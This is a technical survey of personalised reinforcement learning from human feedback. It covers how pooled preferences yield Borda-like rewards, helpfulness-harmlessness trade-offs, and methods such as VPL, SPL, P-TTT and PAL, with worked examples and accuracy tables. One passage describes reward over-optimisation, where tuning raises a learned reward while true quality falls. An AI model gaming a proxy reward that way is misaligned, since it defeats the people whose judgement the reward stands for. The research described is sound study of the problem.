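# Personalised training from human feedback and trade-offs between objectives at test time in large language models

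## How one reward is learned from many people

Personalised training from human feedback fits a large language model to the preferences of a particular user. Related methods let someone choose the balance between aims such as helpfulness and harmlessness at test time, when the model is in use after training. Both differ from the usual practice, in which a developer collects judgements from many people, combines them into one numerical score and trains one model to score highly. Everyone then uses that model, and training has already fixed how it handles cases where the judges disagreed or the aims conflicted.

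The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and most people first saw its results in ChatGPT. It is now one part of post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, last revised in November 2026, Lambert (2025) divides post-training into instruction tuning on example answers, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks where a program can check the answer. Preference tuning deals with style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Differences between people matter most in preference tuning, since the answer to a problem such as a sum is the same for everyone.

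### From comparisons to a policy

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard pipeline. A developer first trains a language model on good example answers. The result is the reference model, and later tuning should not move far from it. The reference model then produces two responses to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. From many such comparisons, the developer trains a reward model, a network that gives any response to a prompt a single score. Finally, the developer tunes the language model so that its responses score well. At this stage the language model is usually called a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability.

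The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Dividing through by exp(r(A)) gives the probability as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function, so the probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to minimise the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the comparisons.

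Tuning the policy then means maximising

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model).

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. Multiplied by β, it becomes the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from departing from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

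This problem has an exact solution. For a prompt x and response y,

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π is the tuned policy, π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, put this distribution back into the objective. The objective turns out to equal β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and the distribution just given, and that divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two are identical. So the tuned policy is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward, and a small β makes the scaling severe.

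Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the solution to express a response's reward as β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two responses' rewards. The developer can then fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

Suppose that 60% of raters prefer response A to response B. The formula fits this exactly when r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the reference model gives the two responses equal probability, the tuned policy's odds of A over B are exp(0.41/β), which is 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. The policy then produces A 60% of the time with β = 1, 69% with β = 0.5, and 98% with β = 0.1. Because the policy is the same for every user, the 40% who prefer B get it only about once in sixty attempts when β = 0.1.

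A reward gap of 0.41 can arise because every rater picks A six times in ten, or because six raters in ten always pick A and the others always pick B. Once the raters' names are removed, the comparisons look the same in both cases, and so does the reward. Early work had some reason to treat disagreement as noise. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time, and taking the majority label of three raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, as one would expect if part of the disagreement were inconsistency. But *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already noted that its questions often had no clear right answer, especially when the responses were similar.

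### What the fitted reward ranks by

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a single reward measures when raters differ. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, most obviously the rater's identity. They proved that when hidden context is present, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the average probability that a rater prefers it to another response drawn at random. The proof assumes unlimited data, random pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give any response any score.

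Their example shows how odd the outcome can be. The table shows how much different raters value each of three responses. The 10% who value B at 1 are all among the 40% who get nothing from A. The last column applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the resulting comparisons, with C fixed at zero.

| Response | Worth to raters | Average worth | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60%, 0 for 40% | 6.0 | 0.57 | 1.03 |
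| B | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0 |

A beats B in 60% of comparisons and C in 60%, while B beats C in 90%. B's wins over C give it the highest fitted reward, even though a majority prefers A to B and A is worth more than twice as much on average. Without C, A's fitted reward is again 0.41 higher than B's. Raising the 10 to 1,000 changes neither of the last two columns, because the fit uses only the raters' choices, which stay the same, and not how strongly they care.

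Another of their examples is an assistant for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The information is very important to a minority and only slightly annoys the rest, but the assistant learns to leave it out because the reward reflects how many people prefer an answer, not how strongly they prefer it.

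A better fit to anonymous comparisons cannot always reveal which response is better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct two populations in which response A is worth 0 to everybody. In the first population, B is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the others, an average of 1. In the second, B is worth 1 to half the raters and −3 to the others, an average of −1. Half of each population prefers A and half prefers B, so no method that receives only anonymous comparisons can tell the populations apart, even though B is better on average in the first and A in the second. However, if the differences between raters have the same random distribution for every response, the fitted reward does rank responses by average worth. Giving strong preferences more weight also has risks, because it gives more influence to the raters with the most extreme preferences.

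All this assumes that raters always pick the response they value more. Real raters are less consistent when their preference is slight, so their comparisons carry some information about how strong their preferences are. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied how much this information helps. In their model, each user values responses between 0 and 1 and chooses between them with Bradley-Terry probabilities based on those values, where a number s sets how sharply choices follow values. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best average value any policy could reach to the average value the trained policy reaches. With no limit on departing from the reference model, RLHF amounts to Borda voting, and for large s its distortion is at least about s. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) has since proved a nearly matching upper bound for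 Borda, s(1 + e^−s)/(1 − e^−s), which is 5.07 when s is 5. With a limit on the KL divergence from the reference model, RLHF's worst-case distortion grows exponentially in s.

These figures describe populations constructed to be difficult, so they are not forecasts, but they show that a single reward is not guaranteed to serve people well even on average. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to win head-to-head votes instead of maximising a score, keeps distortion near s/2 with or without the KL limit. No method can guarantee lower distortion if each user supplies only one comparison. DPO has the same problem as RLHF because the two are equivalent in this analysis. More generally, a training loss acts as a rule for aggregating preferences whether or not its designer intended it to (An and Du, 2026, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*).

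### Known objectives and unknown rewards

Two problems are easily confused here. In the first, the objectives, meaning the separate qualities that reward models score, are known. For example, there is one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and users differ only in how much of one they would give up for the other. In the second, a user's reward is itself unknown and must be inferred from the user's choices. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, use this distinction to separate their work from earlier work on conflicting objectives. In their example, some users want detailed responses and others want concise ones, and a single reward model fitted to both groups rates the two styles as equally good. Telling these users apart requires a user-specific reward model, whose score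 depends on who is asking.

A developer who wants to balance known objectives needs comparisons sorted by objective. Inferring an unknown reward instead requires several comparisons from the same person, with a record that one person made them all.

Discarding the objective behind each rater's judgement does measurable harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which raters had judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite objective, so that a reward model could not guess the objective from the prompt. They then tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness alone preferred the harmful response in 52.4% of pairs. The model trained on harmlessness alone did so in 3.7%,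 but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The model trained on the mixture did so in 25.1%. To reduce this rate, they trained reward models that output a distribution of scores for each response, and ranked responses by the low end of the distribution. One version lowered the rate to 13.4%, but its helpfulness accuracy was two percentage points below that of the ordinary mixed model. This method detects disagreement, but as Poddar and colleagues observe, it cannot predict what a particular user would choose.

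### Measuring a trade-off

A few terms describe the choice between known objectives. For example, a helpfulness reward model and a harmlessness reward model might each score four policies from 0 to 10.

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum, 0.5 and 0.5 | Weighted sum, 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| Q | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| R | 3 | 9 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| T | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

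The pairs 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.8 and 0.2 are trade-off weights, numbers that set how much each objective counts and usually sum to one. Multiplying each score by its trade-off weight and adding the results gives the weighted sum, also known as linear scalarisation. Equal weights favour Q, and a strong emphasis on helpfulness favours P. Poddar and colleagues point out that comparisons reveal differences in reward but not its scale. Two separately trained reward models may therefore score on quite different scales, so weights of 0.5 and 0.5 do not necessarily give the objectives equal importance.

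T is a poor choice under any trade-off weights, because Q beats it on both objectives. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says that one outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that nothing dominates, which here are P, Q and R. Moving from one point on the front to another always makes at least one objective worse. A fixed weighted sum can miss parts of a front that bend inwards, though *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on a result that it reaches every point when the set of attainable average rewards is convex.

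Hypervolume condenses a front into one number. With two objectives, it is the area covered together by the rectangles drawn from a reference point to each outcome, where the reference point is no better than any of the outcomes. With more objectives, the area becomes a volume. From the reference point (0, 0), R covers 27, Q adds 24, P adds 4 and T adds nothing, for a hypervolume of 55. From (2, 1), the same policies have a hypervolume of 30, so two hypervolumes are comparable only if they share a reference point and a scale. Zitzler and Thiele introduced the measure in 1998, and *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) still treats it as the standard measure of how well a set of policies covers the front.

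Every score in the table comes from a reward model, which is a weakness. Suppose a developer trains Q further on the equally weighted sum until its scores reach 9 and 8, raising the sum from 6.5 to 8.5. If new human ratings of the same responses, on the same scale, fall from 6.5 to 5, the developer has over-optimised the learned reward, raising it while lowering the quality it is meant to measure.

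*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured overoptimisation by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of humans. The study trained a second, proxy reward model on the gold model's labels, then optimised against the proxy while tracking the gold score. The gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and later fell. DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same kind of curve fits them, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

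### The argument over a shared reward

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, makes the fullest case against a shared reward. A few thousand raters set the reward for a model that billions may use, and the "average user" it serves may match nobody. Gârbacea again uses a 60/40 split as an example, this time between direct answers and answers with careful caveats. More importantly, such splits accumulate, so someone in the minority on formality, level of detail and style gets a model that is wrong for them on all three. If each split were 60/40 and independent, only 22% of people would be in the majority on all three.

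Gârbacea also claims that personalisation helps minorities without harming the majority, and cites gains of 15 to 30% over non-personalised baselines on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language tasks. These gains suggest that information about a user is useful, but they don't establish whether a reward learned from one person's few choices is good enough to train on. The best argument for a shared reward is that pooling many people's choices gives far more data for every parameter.

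Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that tuning on M comparisons can raise the true reward by at most √(2 ln(1 + 2pM)) of its standard deviations, however large the KL divergence. Here p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is one in a thousand, twenty comparisons from a single user allow a gain of at most about 0.28 standard deviations. Pooling 300,000 comparisons raises the limit to about 3.6, and ten times as many would raise it only to about 4.2. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted dependence on the square root of log M accounted for about 95 to 99% of the variation in the best gain achieved. They also advise letting the KL divergence grow only as fast as log(pM), so a reward learned from little data supports less tuning before over-optimisation sets in.

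In those experiments, however, a single gold reward model supplied all the labels, so every added comparison was evidence about the same reward. When people want different things, pooling more data gives a more exact estimate of the Borda compromise but does not help the person who wanted B. Pooling is the right way to deal with noise and with ignorance of what people have in common, but it does not resolve real disagreement.

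The other argument for a shared reward is that it provides common standards. If each user's model behaves differently, it becomes harder to audit the system, hold its maker to account or know that people are being treated fairly. Gârbacea accepts this concern but replies that style can vary while accuracy and safety stay fixed. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, likewise place personal preferences within bounds set by universal values. The reply is sound but incomplete, because people can still disagree about where the bounds should lie.

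To address the shortage of data, Gârbacea proposes sharing most of the learning across users. A developer can keep the main model fixed and train a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, for each user. One existing system serves thousands of adapters at once from a single graphics processor. Alternatively, the reward can combine a universal component, learned from everyone's comparisons, with a user-specific component small enough to estimate from a few of that user's comparisons.

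## Variational preference learning: inferring a user from a few comparisons

Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains one reward model for everybody but gives it a second input, a list of numbers, z, that represents whatever makes one person's choices differ from another's. The system infers z from a few comparisons by the same person, without being told what the numbers mean or which values belong to whom. VPL therefore needs a record of who made which comparisons, which a developer already has if raters receive their questions in batches.

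Suppose z is a single number, a response's reward is z times its level of detail, and two responses differ in detail by 2. If a user has z = 1, the Bradley-Terry formula gives an 88% chance that the user picks the more detailed response, and if z = −1 it gives 12%. In the language experiments, z had 512 or 1,024 dimensions, and training determined what each meant.

### Learning z and the reward together

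VPL trains two networks, an encoder and a reward model. The encoder takes several comparisons by one person and returns a mean and a variance for each dimension of z. These define a distribution over z, which suits the task better than a single value because a few comparisons rarely identify a user completely. The reward model takes a response y and a value of z and returns a score, r(y, z).

Ideally, training would make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. But z is hidden, so the probability of a choice is an average over every possible z, and computing that average exactly is impractical. VPL instead maximises a lower bound on the logarithm of this probability, a standard device from variational inference:

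average of log P(choice | z) over z drawn from q − κ × KL(q ‖ p).

Here q is the encoder's distribution for this user, and p is the prior, the distribution over z before any of the user's comparisons are seen. Both are multivariate Gaussians. The coefficient κ weights the second term, and the expression is a true lower bound when κ is 1.

The first term measures how well the reward model predicts the user's choices. The reward model scores both responses using a value of z drawn from q, and the term is high when the Bradley-Terry formula gives a high probability to the response the user chose. Maximising this term therefore trains the encoder to produce values of z that improve these predictions.

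The second term penalises the encoder for moving away from the prior. If a user's comparisons carry no information about their preferences, the encoder can return the prior without penalty, and it should depart from the prior only as far as better predictions justify. This discourages the encoder from memorising individual raters and keeps their vectors in one region, so that a z drawn at random from the prior represents a plausible user.

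For language, a pretrained model turns each prompt and response into a vector. A small network combines the two vectors in each comparison, and an attention layer merges the user's comparisons into the distribution over z. The reward model takes a sample from this distribution and the vector of the response being scored as input. On larger datasets, the encoder learned well only when Poddar and colleagues repeated each training comparison four or eight times, each time with a different set of the same rater's other comparisons.

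### A policy that takes z as input

To train a policy, the developer draws z from the prior, gives it to the policy as an extra input and uses r(y, z) with the same z as the reward. Over many draws, a single policy learns to behave differently for different users. At test time, a new user compares a few pairs of responses, the encoder turns these choices into a distribution over z, and the policy runs with a z drawn from that distribution, without any parameters being updated.

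Poddar and colleagues tested this in simulated control tasks, such as steering through a maze to the user's preferred goal or putting a bowl where the user wants it. In the maze, the policy trained on an ordinary shared reward went to a wrong goal, while VPL's policy did nearly as well as one given the true goal. VPL also beat the shared reward in a version of the bowl task with 100 users, who ranked five possible places in different orders. The language experiments, however, covered only reward models, so they show how well z predicts choices but not whether a language model that receives z gives better answers.

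Comparisons do not determine the scale of a reward, which causes a problem in policy training. Poddar and colleagues illustrate it with rewards of 100 and 50, which fit a choice exactly as well as 50 and 0, although the gap is the same in both cases. The gap is also poorly determined when a user is consistent. If a user always picks A over B, a gap of 5 gives that choice a probability of 99.3% and a gap of 50 gives it practically 100%. Both fit, so the gap learned depends on details such as how long training runs. If a user picks A only six times in ten, the best-fitting gap is 0.41. Consistent users can therefore end up with much larger rewards than hesitant ones, even though nothing shows that they care more. A policy trained on all users together then mostly follows those with the largest rewards.

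VPL addresses this by using the reward model to classify pairs. It replaces the raw reward of a response with the average probability that this user would prefer it to other responses. The control experiments used 1,000 other responses for this average. The result lies between 0 and 1 for every user. This is the Borda count again, but computed for one user, so it no longer mixes people with conflicting preferences. It still discards some information about how strongly the user feels. In the maze, it gave a higher success rate than the unscaled rewards or two simpler corrections. One of those corrections, dividing by the user's average reward, failed badly.

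### Choosing what to ask a new user

Some comparisons reveal much more about a user than others. If two equally common kinds of user always answer a question differently, the answer shows which kind a user is, which is one bit of information. If one kind picks response A 80% of the time and the other picks it 20% of the time, the answer gives about 0.28 bits. A question that both kinds answer the same way gives no information about which kind a user is.

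VPL can estimate this value because its encoder returns a distribution over z. It maximises the mutual information between the answers and z, which is the uncertainty about z before the answers minus the average uncertainty after them. The procedure draws many random sets of two to eight comparisons, runs the encoder on every possible pattern of answers to each set, and keeps the set with the highest mutual information. The developer does this once, after training, and every new user then gets the same questions. For the control tasks, Poddar and colleagues report in one place that this halved the number of questions needed, and in another that about two chosen questions matched about eight random ones.

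*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPE, a system for language-model users that, unlike a fixed questionnaire, can follow up on an answer. It also represents each user by a hidden z, but it asks directly about qualities such as level of detail instead of asking for comparisons. After each answer, it updates its distribution over z by Bayes' rule and picks the next question with the highest expected information gain.

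With five questions per simulated user, CAPE's answers to medical, mathematical, commonsense and social problems reached 80.8% alignment with the users' preferences, compared with 68.5% for a model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. When two users answered a question differently, CAPE changed its next question 39 to 62% of the time, while the other model did so at most 28% of the time. But most of CAPE's advantage came from having learned which preferences tend to go together. Choosing questions adaptively saved only about one question per conversation. To learn those patterns, CAPE also needs complete preference profiles from earlier users, which is far more than VPL needs.

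Reinforcement learning can still teach a model to ask about its user when the reward specifically encourages this. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025), a model received extra reward for improving its prediction of the user's type. In tutoring conversations, it learned to ask about the type in its first turn.

### Accuracy on constructed users

Poddar and colleagues had no large dataset of real people with diverging preferences, so they constructed users for two language datasets. In Pets, GPT-4 wrote the responses, which are sentences about animals. Both kinds of user like birds best and rabbits least, but one kind prefers dogs to cats and the other the reverse. The second dataset, UltraFeedback-P, starts from 64,000 pairs of responses with separate ratings for several qualities. One version, UF-P-2, has a user who always prefers the more helpful response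 and another who always prefers the more honest one. UF-P-4 adds a user who judges responses by instruction following and another who judges them by truthfulness.

The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each reward model predicted correctly. The distributional model, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, receives no information about the user.

| Reward model | Pets, dogs against cats | Pets, all pairs | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | UF-P-2 with Llama 2 7B |
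|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 63.3 | 94.9 | 49.8 | 53.5 | 47.2 |
| Distributional | 70.6 | 95.0 | 49.6 | 52.9 | 49.5 |
| VPL | 100 | 100 | 74.8 | 61.5 | 76.4 |

All columns but the last use GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Poddar and colleagues put the overall improvement over earlier methods at 10 to 25%. On the UltraFeedback data, VPL beats the shared reward model by 8 percentage points with four users, and by 25 or 29 points with two.

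The construction of UF-P-2 exaggerates how badly a shared reward performs. Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which the two users agreed or had no clear preference, which left about 4,000 pairs on which they disagreed. A reward model with no information about the user agrees with exactly one of them on each pair, so it cannot score above 50% on the full set. VPL's task is also easier than inferring a new user's preferences, because the two users at test time are the same as in training. The encoder only needs to identify which of them made the eight comparisons.

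UF-P-4 is harder, partly because some of the comparisons given to the encoder don't distinguish between all four users. When Poddar and colleagues trained and tested on the honesty user alone, an ordinary reward model reached 77.0% and VPL 77.2%, so the second input didn't hurt performance when there was nothing to personalise. But VPL reached only 61.5% across all four users, which suggests that it often failed to identify the user or to make full use of z.

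VPL still beat the shared reward model when a quarter of the user's answers given to the encoder were wrong, and longer lists of comparisons made it more robust to such errors. When half of the answers were wrong, the comparisons contained no information about the user, and VPL was only as accurate as the shared model.

For the UltraFeedback experiments, Poddar and colleagues set κ to 0, which removes the penalty for departing from the prior. That does not weaken the accuracy figures, but nothing then keeps the users' vectors near the prior. If a personalised language model were trained on draws from the prior, it might therefore be trained on values of z that no user has.

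### Encoders that carry no information about the user

In *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that VPL's encoder often stops encoding information about the user. This failure, called posterior collapse, was already known from variational autoencoders, on which VPL's design draws. The reward model sees the whole prompt and response, so it can predict many choices without z. Human feedback is noisy and hard to compress, so z is unreliable early in training and the reward model learns to ignore it. Encoding the user then does little to improve predictions, and the second term of the objective falls to zero if the encoder returns the prior for everyone, which leaves a single shared reward.

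To test for collapse, they swap the chosen and rejected responses in all of one user's comparisons, which creates an imaginary user with exactly opposite tastes. An encoder that has learned anything about preferences must treat the two users differently. On Pets with Llama 3.2 3B, the mean of z changed sign and the variance stayed the same. With the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the encoder gave both users the same distribution.

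Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL) turns the successful pattern into a training requirement. It adds a penalty,

½ × (1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η × ½ × (1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′)),

where μ and ℓ are the means and log-variances for the real user, μ′ and ℓ′ are those for the imaginary opposite, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The penalty is zero when the means point in opposite directions and the log-variances in the same direction. An encoder that gives both users the same output cannot reach zero.

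SPL also passes z through a series of invertible steps that reshape the bell curve into a more flexible distribution. At each step, the part of the encoder's output that reverses under the exchange shifts z, and the part that stays the same rescales it. SPL's reward model also adjusts how much z counts, so that a clear signal about the user has more influence than a doubtful one.

Kim and Kim measured collapse by the share of z's dimensions whose mean varies from user to user. On UF-P-4, VPL's share was zero for both Llama models at all three values of κ tested, while SPL's was between 77% and 96%. With the 8B model, SPL predicted 62.2% of choices correctly, compared with 57.1% for VPL and 57.4% for a shared reward. SPL added less than 2% to training time.

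The results on UF-P-2 support this explanation less well. VPL collapsed only at the smallest κ, where the pull towards the prior is weakest, so that pull cannot be the whole cause. At a higher κ, 91% of the dimensions varied between users, yet VPL's accuracy was 62.7%, compared with 62.6% for the shared model. The encoder's output evidently varied with its input but was not useful. SPL reached only 63.7%. A shared reward could not have scored 62% if every test pair appeared once with each user's label, so this version of UF-P-2 must differ in composition from the original, and the two sets of accuracies are not directly comparable.

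Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, observed the same collapse in simulated control tasks with many variables and long action sequences. They also object that VPL requires a fixed number of comparisons from each new user. The language version is more flexible, since Poddar and colleagues gave it two to eight comparisons on UF-P-4.

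Collapse is even more likely when each user's comparisons stay on their device. Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, countered this by building each device's prior from other users' distributions over z and by pushing different kinds of user apart. For simulated users not seen in training, their language model won 63% of helpfulness judgements against a fixed baseline, compared with 49% for plain VPL. However, the server still receives a summary of each training user's z.

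### Storing a user's comparisons in parameters

Instead of compressing a user into z, one can put the user's earlier comparisons in the reward model's prompt and train the model to use them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested this with a variant of the exchange, reversing the chosen and rejected labels in the prompt and keeping only cases in which the reversed history clearly implied the opposite preference on the new pair. A model that used the comparisons correctly would change every prediction it had previously got right, but these models changed 14% of them on average.

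On UF-P-2, adding the comparisons raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on its training data from 48% to 97%, so the model was not simply overlooking them. But its accuracy on new pairs was only 53%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model was relying on shortcuts, such as which questions appeared in the user's history, instead of learning what the user liked. An explicit instruction to attend to the labels did not reliably help. It raised the proportion of changed predictions from 7% to 9% on UF-P-2 and lowered it from 21% to 8% on UF-P-4.

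Their method, Preference-Aligned Test-Time Training (P-TTT), writes the comparisons into a small set of fast-changing parameters. These are existing matrices in every sixth layer of the reward model. Each user starts from the shared matrix W₀, and each comparison changes the current matrix W to

W + η × v × (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ.

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are the layer's activations at the last token of the chosen and rejected responses, so each summarises a whole response. The vector v comes from the part of the model that produces the final score, and it points in a direction associated with higher reward. The step size η was 0.5.

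When the model scores a new response with activation k, the user's comparisons shift the layer's output along v by η times the sum of (k⁺ − k⁻)·k over those comparisons. A response therefore gains reward if it resembles the responses the user chose more than those they rejected. Reversing all the labels exactly reverses this shift, at least in the single-layer case that Wang and colleagues analyse. The shared part of the reward does not change, so a prediction changes only if the shift is large enough to outweigh it. In the reversal test, P-TTT changed 78% of its predictions.

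The update needs no backpropagation, the compute-heavy backward pass of ordinary training, because the formula gives the change directly. Once the comparisons are encoded in the parameters, they can be removed from the prompt. Scoring was 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as with the comparisons in the prompt, and 6 to 10 times as fast as fine-tuning the reward model for each user.

Wang and colleagues gave every method four comparisons per user. Besides the UltraFeedback users they used PersonalLLM, which simulates users by combining ten existing reward models in different proportions. These are the accuracies, in per cent, with Qwen2.5 0.5B as the base model:

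| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 49.9 | 58.4 | 48.8 |
| VPL | 50.2 | 57.7 | 50.1 |
| SPL | 52.7 | 58.8 | 50.2 |
| Comparisons in the prompt | 53.3 | 60.5 | 51.1 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 69.6 | 59.4 | 58.2 |
| P-TTT | 75.4 | 64.0 | 61.3 |

Results with Llama 3.2 1B were similar. Accuracy on UF-P-2 fell to 50.1% when Wang and colleagues replaced the preference-based update with one meant for predicting text, and to 59.5% when they updated and applied the parameters at every token instead of once per response.

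P-TTT's 75.4% on UF-P-2 is almost the same as the 74.8% that Poddar and colleagues first reported for VPL with GPT-2. The table shows a large difference because VPL did no better than a shared reward when Wang and colleagues ran it, and Kim and Kim found the same. Wang and colleagues used different base models and half as many comparisons per user as Poddar and colleagues, and either change might explain the drop. VPL can work on these data, but two later groups got no benefit from it, which is a serious weakness in a method that has to work for untested users.

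PersonalLLM comes closest to that situation. Half of its 2,000 test cases come from 20 simulated users who were absent from training, and the users differ by degrees instead of falling into two or four types. After seeing four comparisons, P-TTT, the best of these methods, correctly predicted 61.3% of the choices with Qwen and 62.5% with Llama across all the test cases.

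## PAL and Meta Reward Modeling: a user as a mix of shared reward functions

VPL's reward model may use the hidden vector z in any way that training finds. A simpler family of methods allows only one use. These methods learn a small set of reward functions from everyone's comparisons, then describe each user by a short list of mixing numbers, one for each function:

r_user(x, y) = Σ_k w_k r_k(x, y).

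Here r_k is the k-th shared function and w_k is its weight for this user. Recommender systems have long treated people's film ratings as similar mixtures of a few common patterns. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models. In its experiments, a frozen reward model turns each prompt and response into 4,096 numbers, and each r_k is a linear function of those numbers. LoRe needs only the weights w_k for each user, rather than the 4,096 coefficients that a separate linear reward would need.

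### Estimating w from a few answers

Suppose there are two shared functions, one that rewards detail and another that rewards warmth. A new user's mixing numbers are w for detail and 1 − w for warmth. The user makes three choices, and for each, the table gives the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's.

| Comparison | Gap in detail | Gap in warmth | Gap in the user's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
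| 1 | +2 | −1 | 3w − 1 |
| 2 | −1 | +2 | 2 − 3w |
| 3 | +2 | 0 | 2w |

The Bradley-Terry formula turns each gap in the last column into a probability, and the product of the three is the probability of all the user's choices. This probability is 0.12 for w = 0, 0.28 for w = 0.5 and 0.21 for w = 1, and it peaks at 0.29 for w ≈ 0.61. The user's mixing numbers are therefore 0.61 and 0.39. The shared functions stay fixed, so finding w is an ordinary logistic regression with very few unknowns. With only three answers, though, w = 0.5 fits almost as well as w = 0.61.

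*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduced PReF, which chooses each question based on the user's earlier answers. It finds the combination of reward functions about which those answers give the least information, then generates two responses that differ in that combination. For example, if the first few pairs differed only in detail, the next pair should be equally detailed but differ in warmth. PReF needs 10 to 20 questions to estimate a user's mix of reward functions. In tests with simulated raters, 15 chosen questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

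Learning the functions themselves is harder, because the mixing weights and the functions multiply each other and training can settle on a poor combination. PReF gets a reasonable starting point by factorising the table of who preferred what. This requires several people to judge the same pairs of responses. Most datasets don't have such overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues mostly used language models to simulate raters.

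The PReF paper also includes a small study with 28 volunteers. Each made 15 choices, which PReF used to estimate their mixing numbers, then 15 more between a default GPT-4o response and a personalised one. The volunteers preferred the personalised response 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57 to 77%. The study did not test responses tuned to a shared reward, which might also have gained some of that margin over the default.

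### Prototypes in PAL

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds on the ideal-point model, which dates from 1950. In that model, each person has a favourite point on a map of the options and prefers whatever lies closer to it. PAL learns the map with a neural network, f. It learns a few prototypes, p₁ to p_K, rather than a separate point for each user, and places each user at Σ_k w_k p_k. The weights w_k can't be negative and must sum to one, so every user lies somewhere between the prototypes.

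In the PAL-A version, the reward of a response is minus its squared distance from the user's point. If f is linear, this is again a weighted sum of shared rewards, where r_k is minus the squared distance to prototype k. This is because the squared distance to a mix of prototypes equals the same mix of the squared distances to each prototype, minus an amount that is the same for every response and so cancels in comparisons. In PAL-B, each prototype is a function of the prompt, and the reward is a weighted sum even if f is not linear. Chen and colleagues recommend PAL-B as the default.

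A developer can change the distance measure, the number of prototypes, or the language model that encodes the responses, and leave the rest of the method unchanged. The small version trains only a two-layer network on top of a frozen language model, and the large version trains the language model as well.

Chen and colleagues also proved how much data PAL-A needs when f is linear and the responses are random. Let D be the length of a response's vector, N the number of training users and m the number of comparisons from a new user. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the extra loss compared with the best possible map and prototypes is at most about

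√((D² + DK²)/N) + √(K/m).

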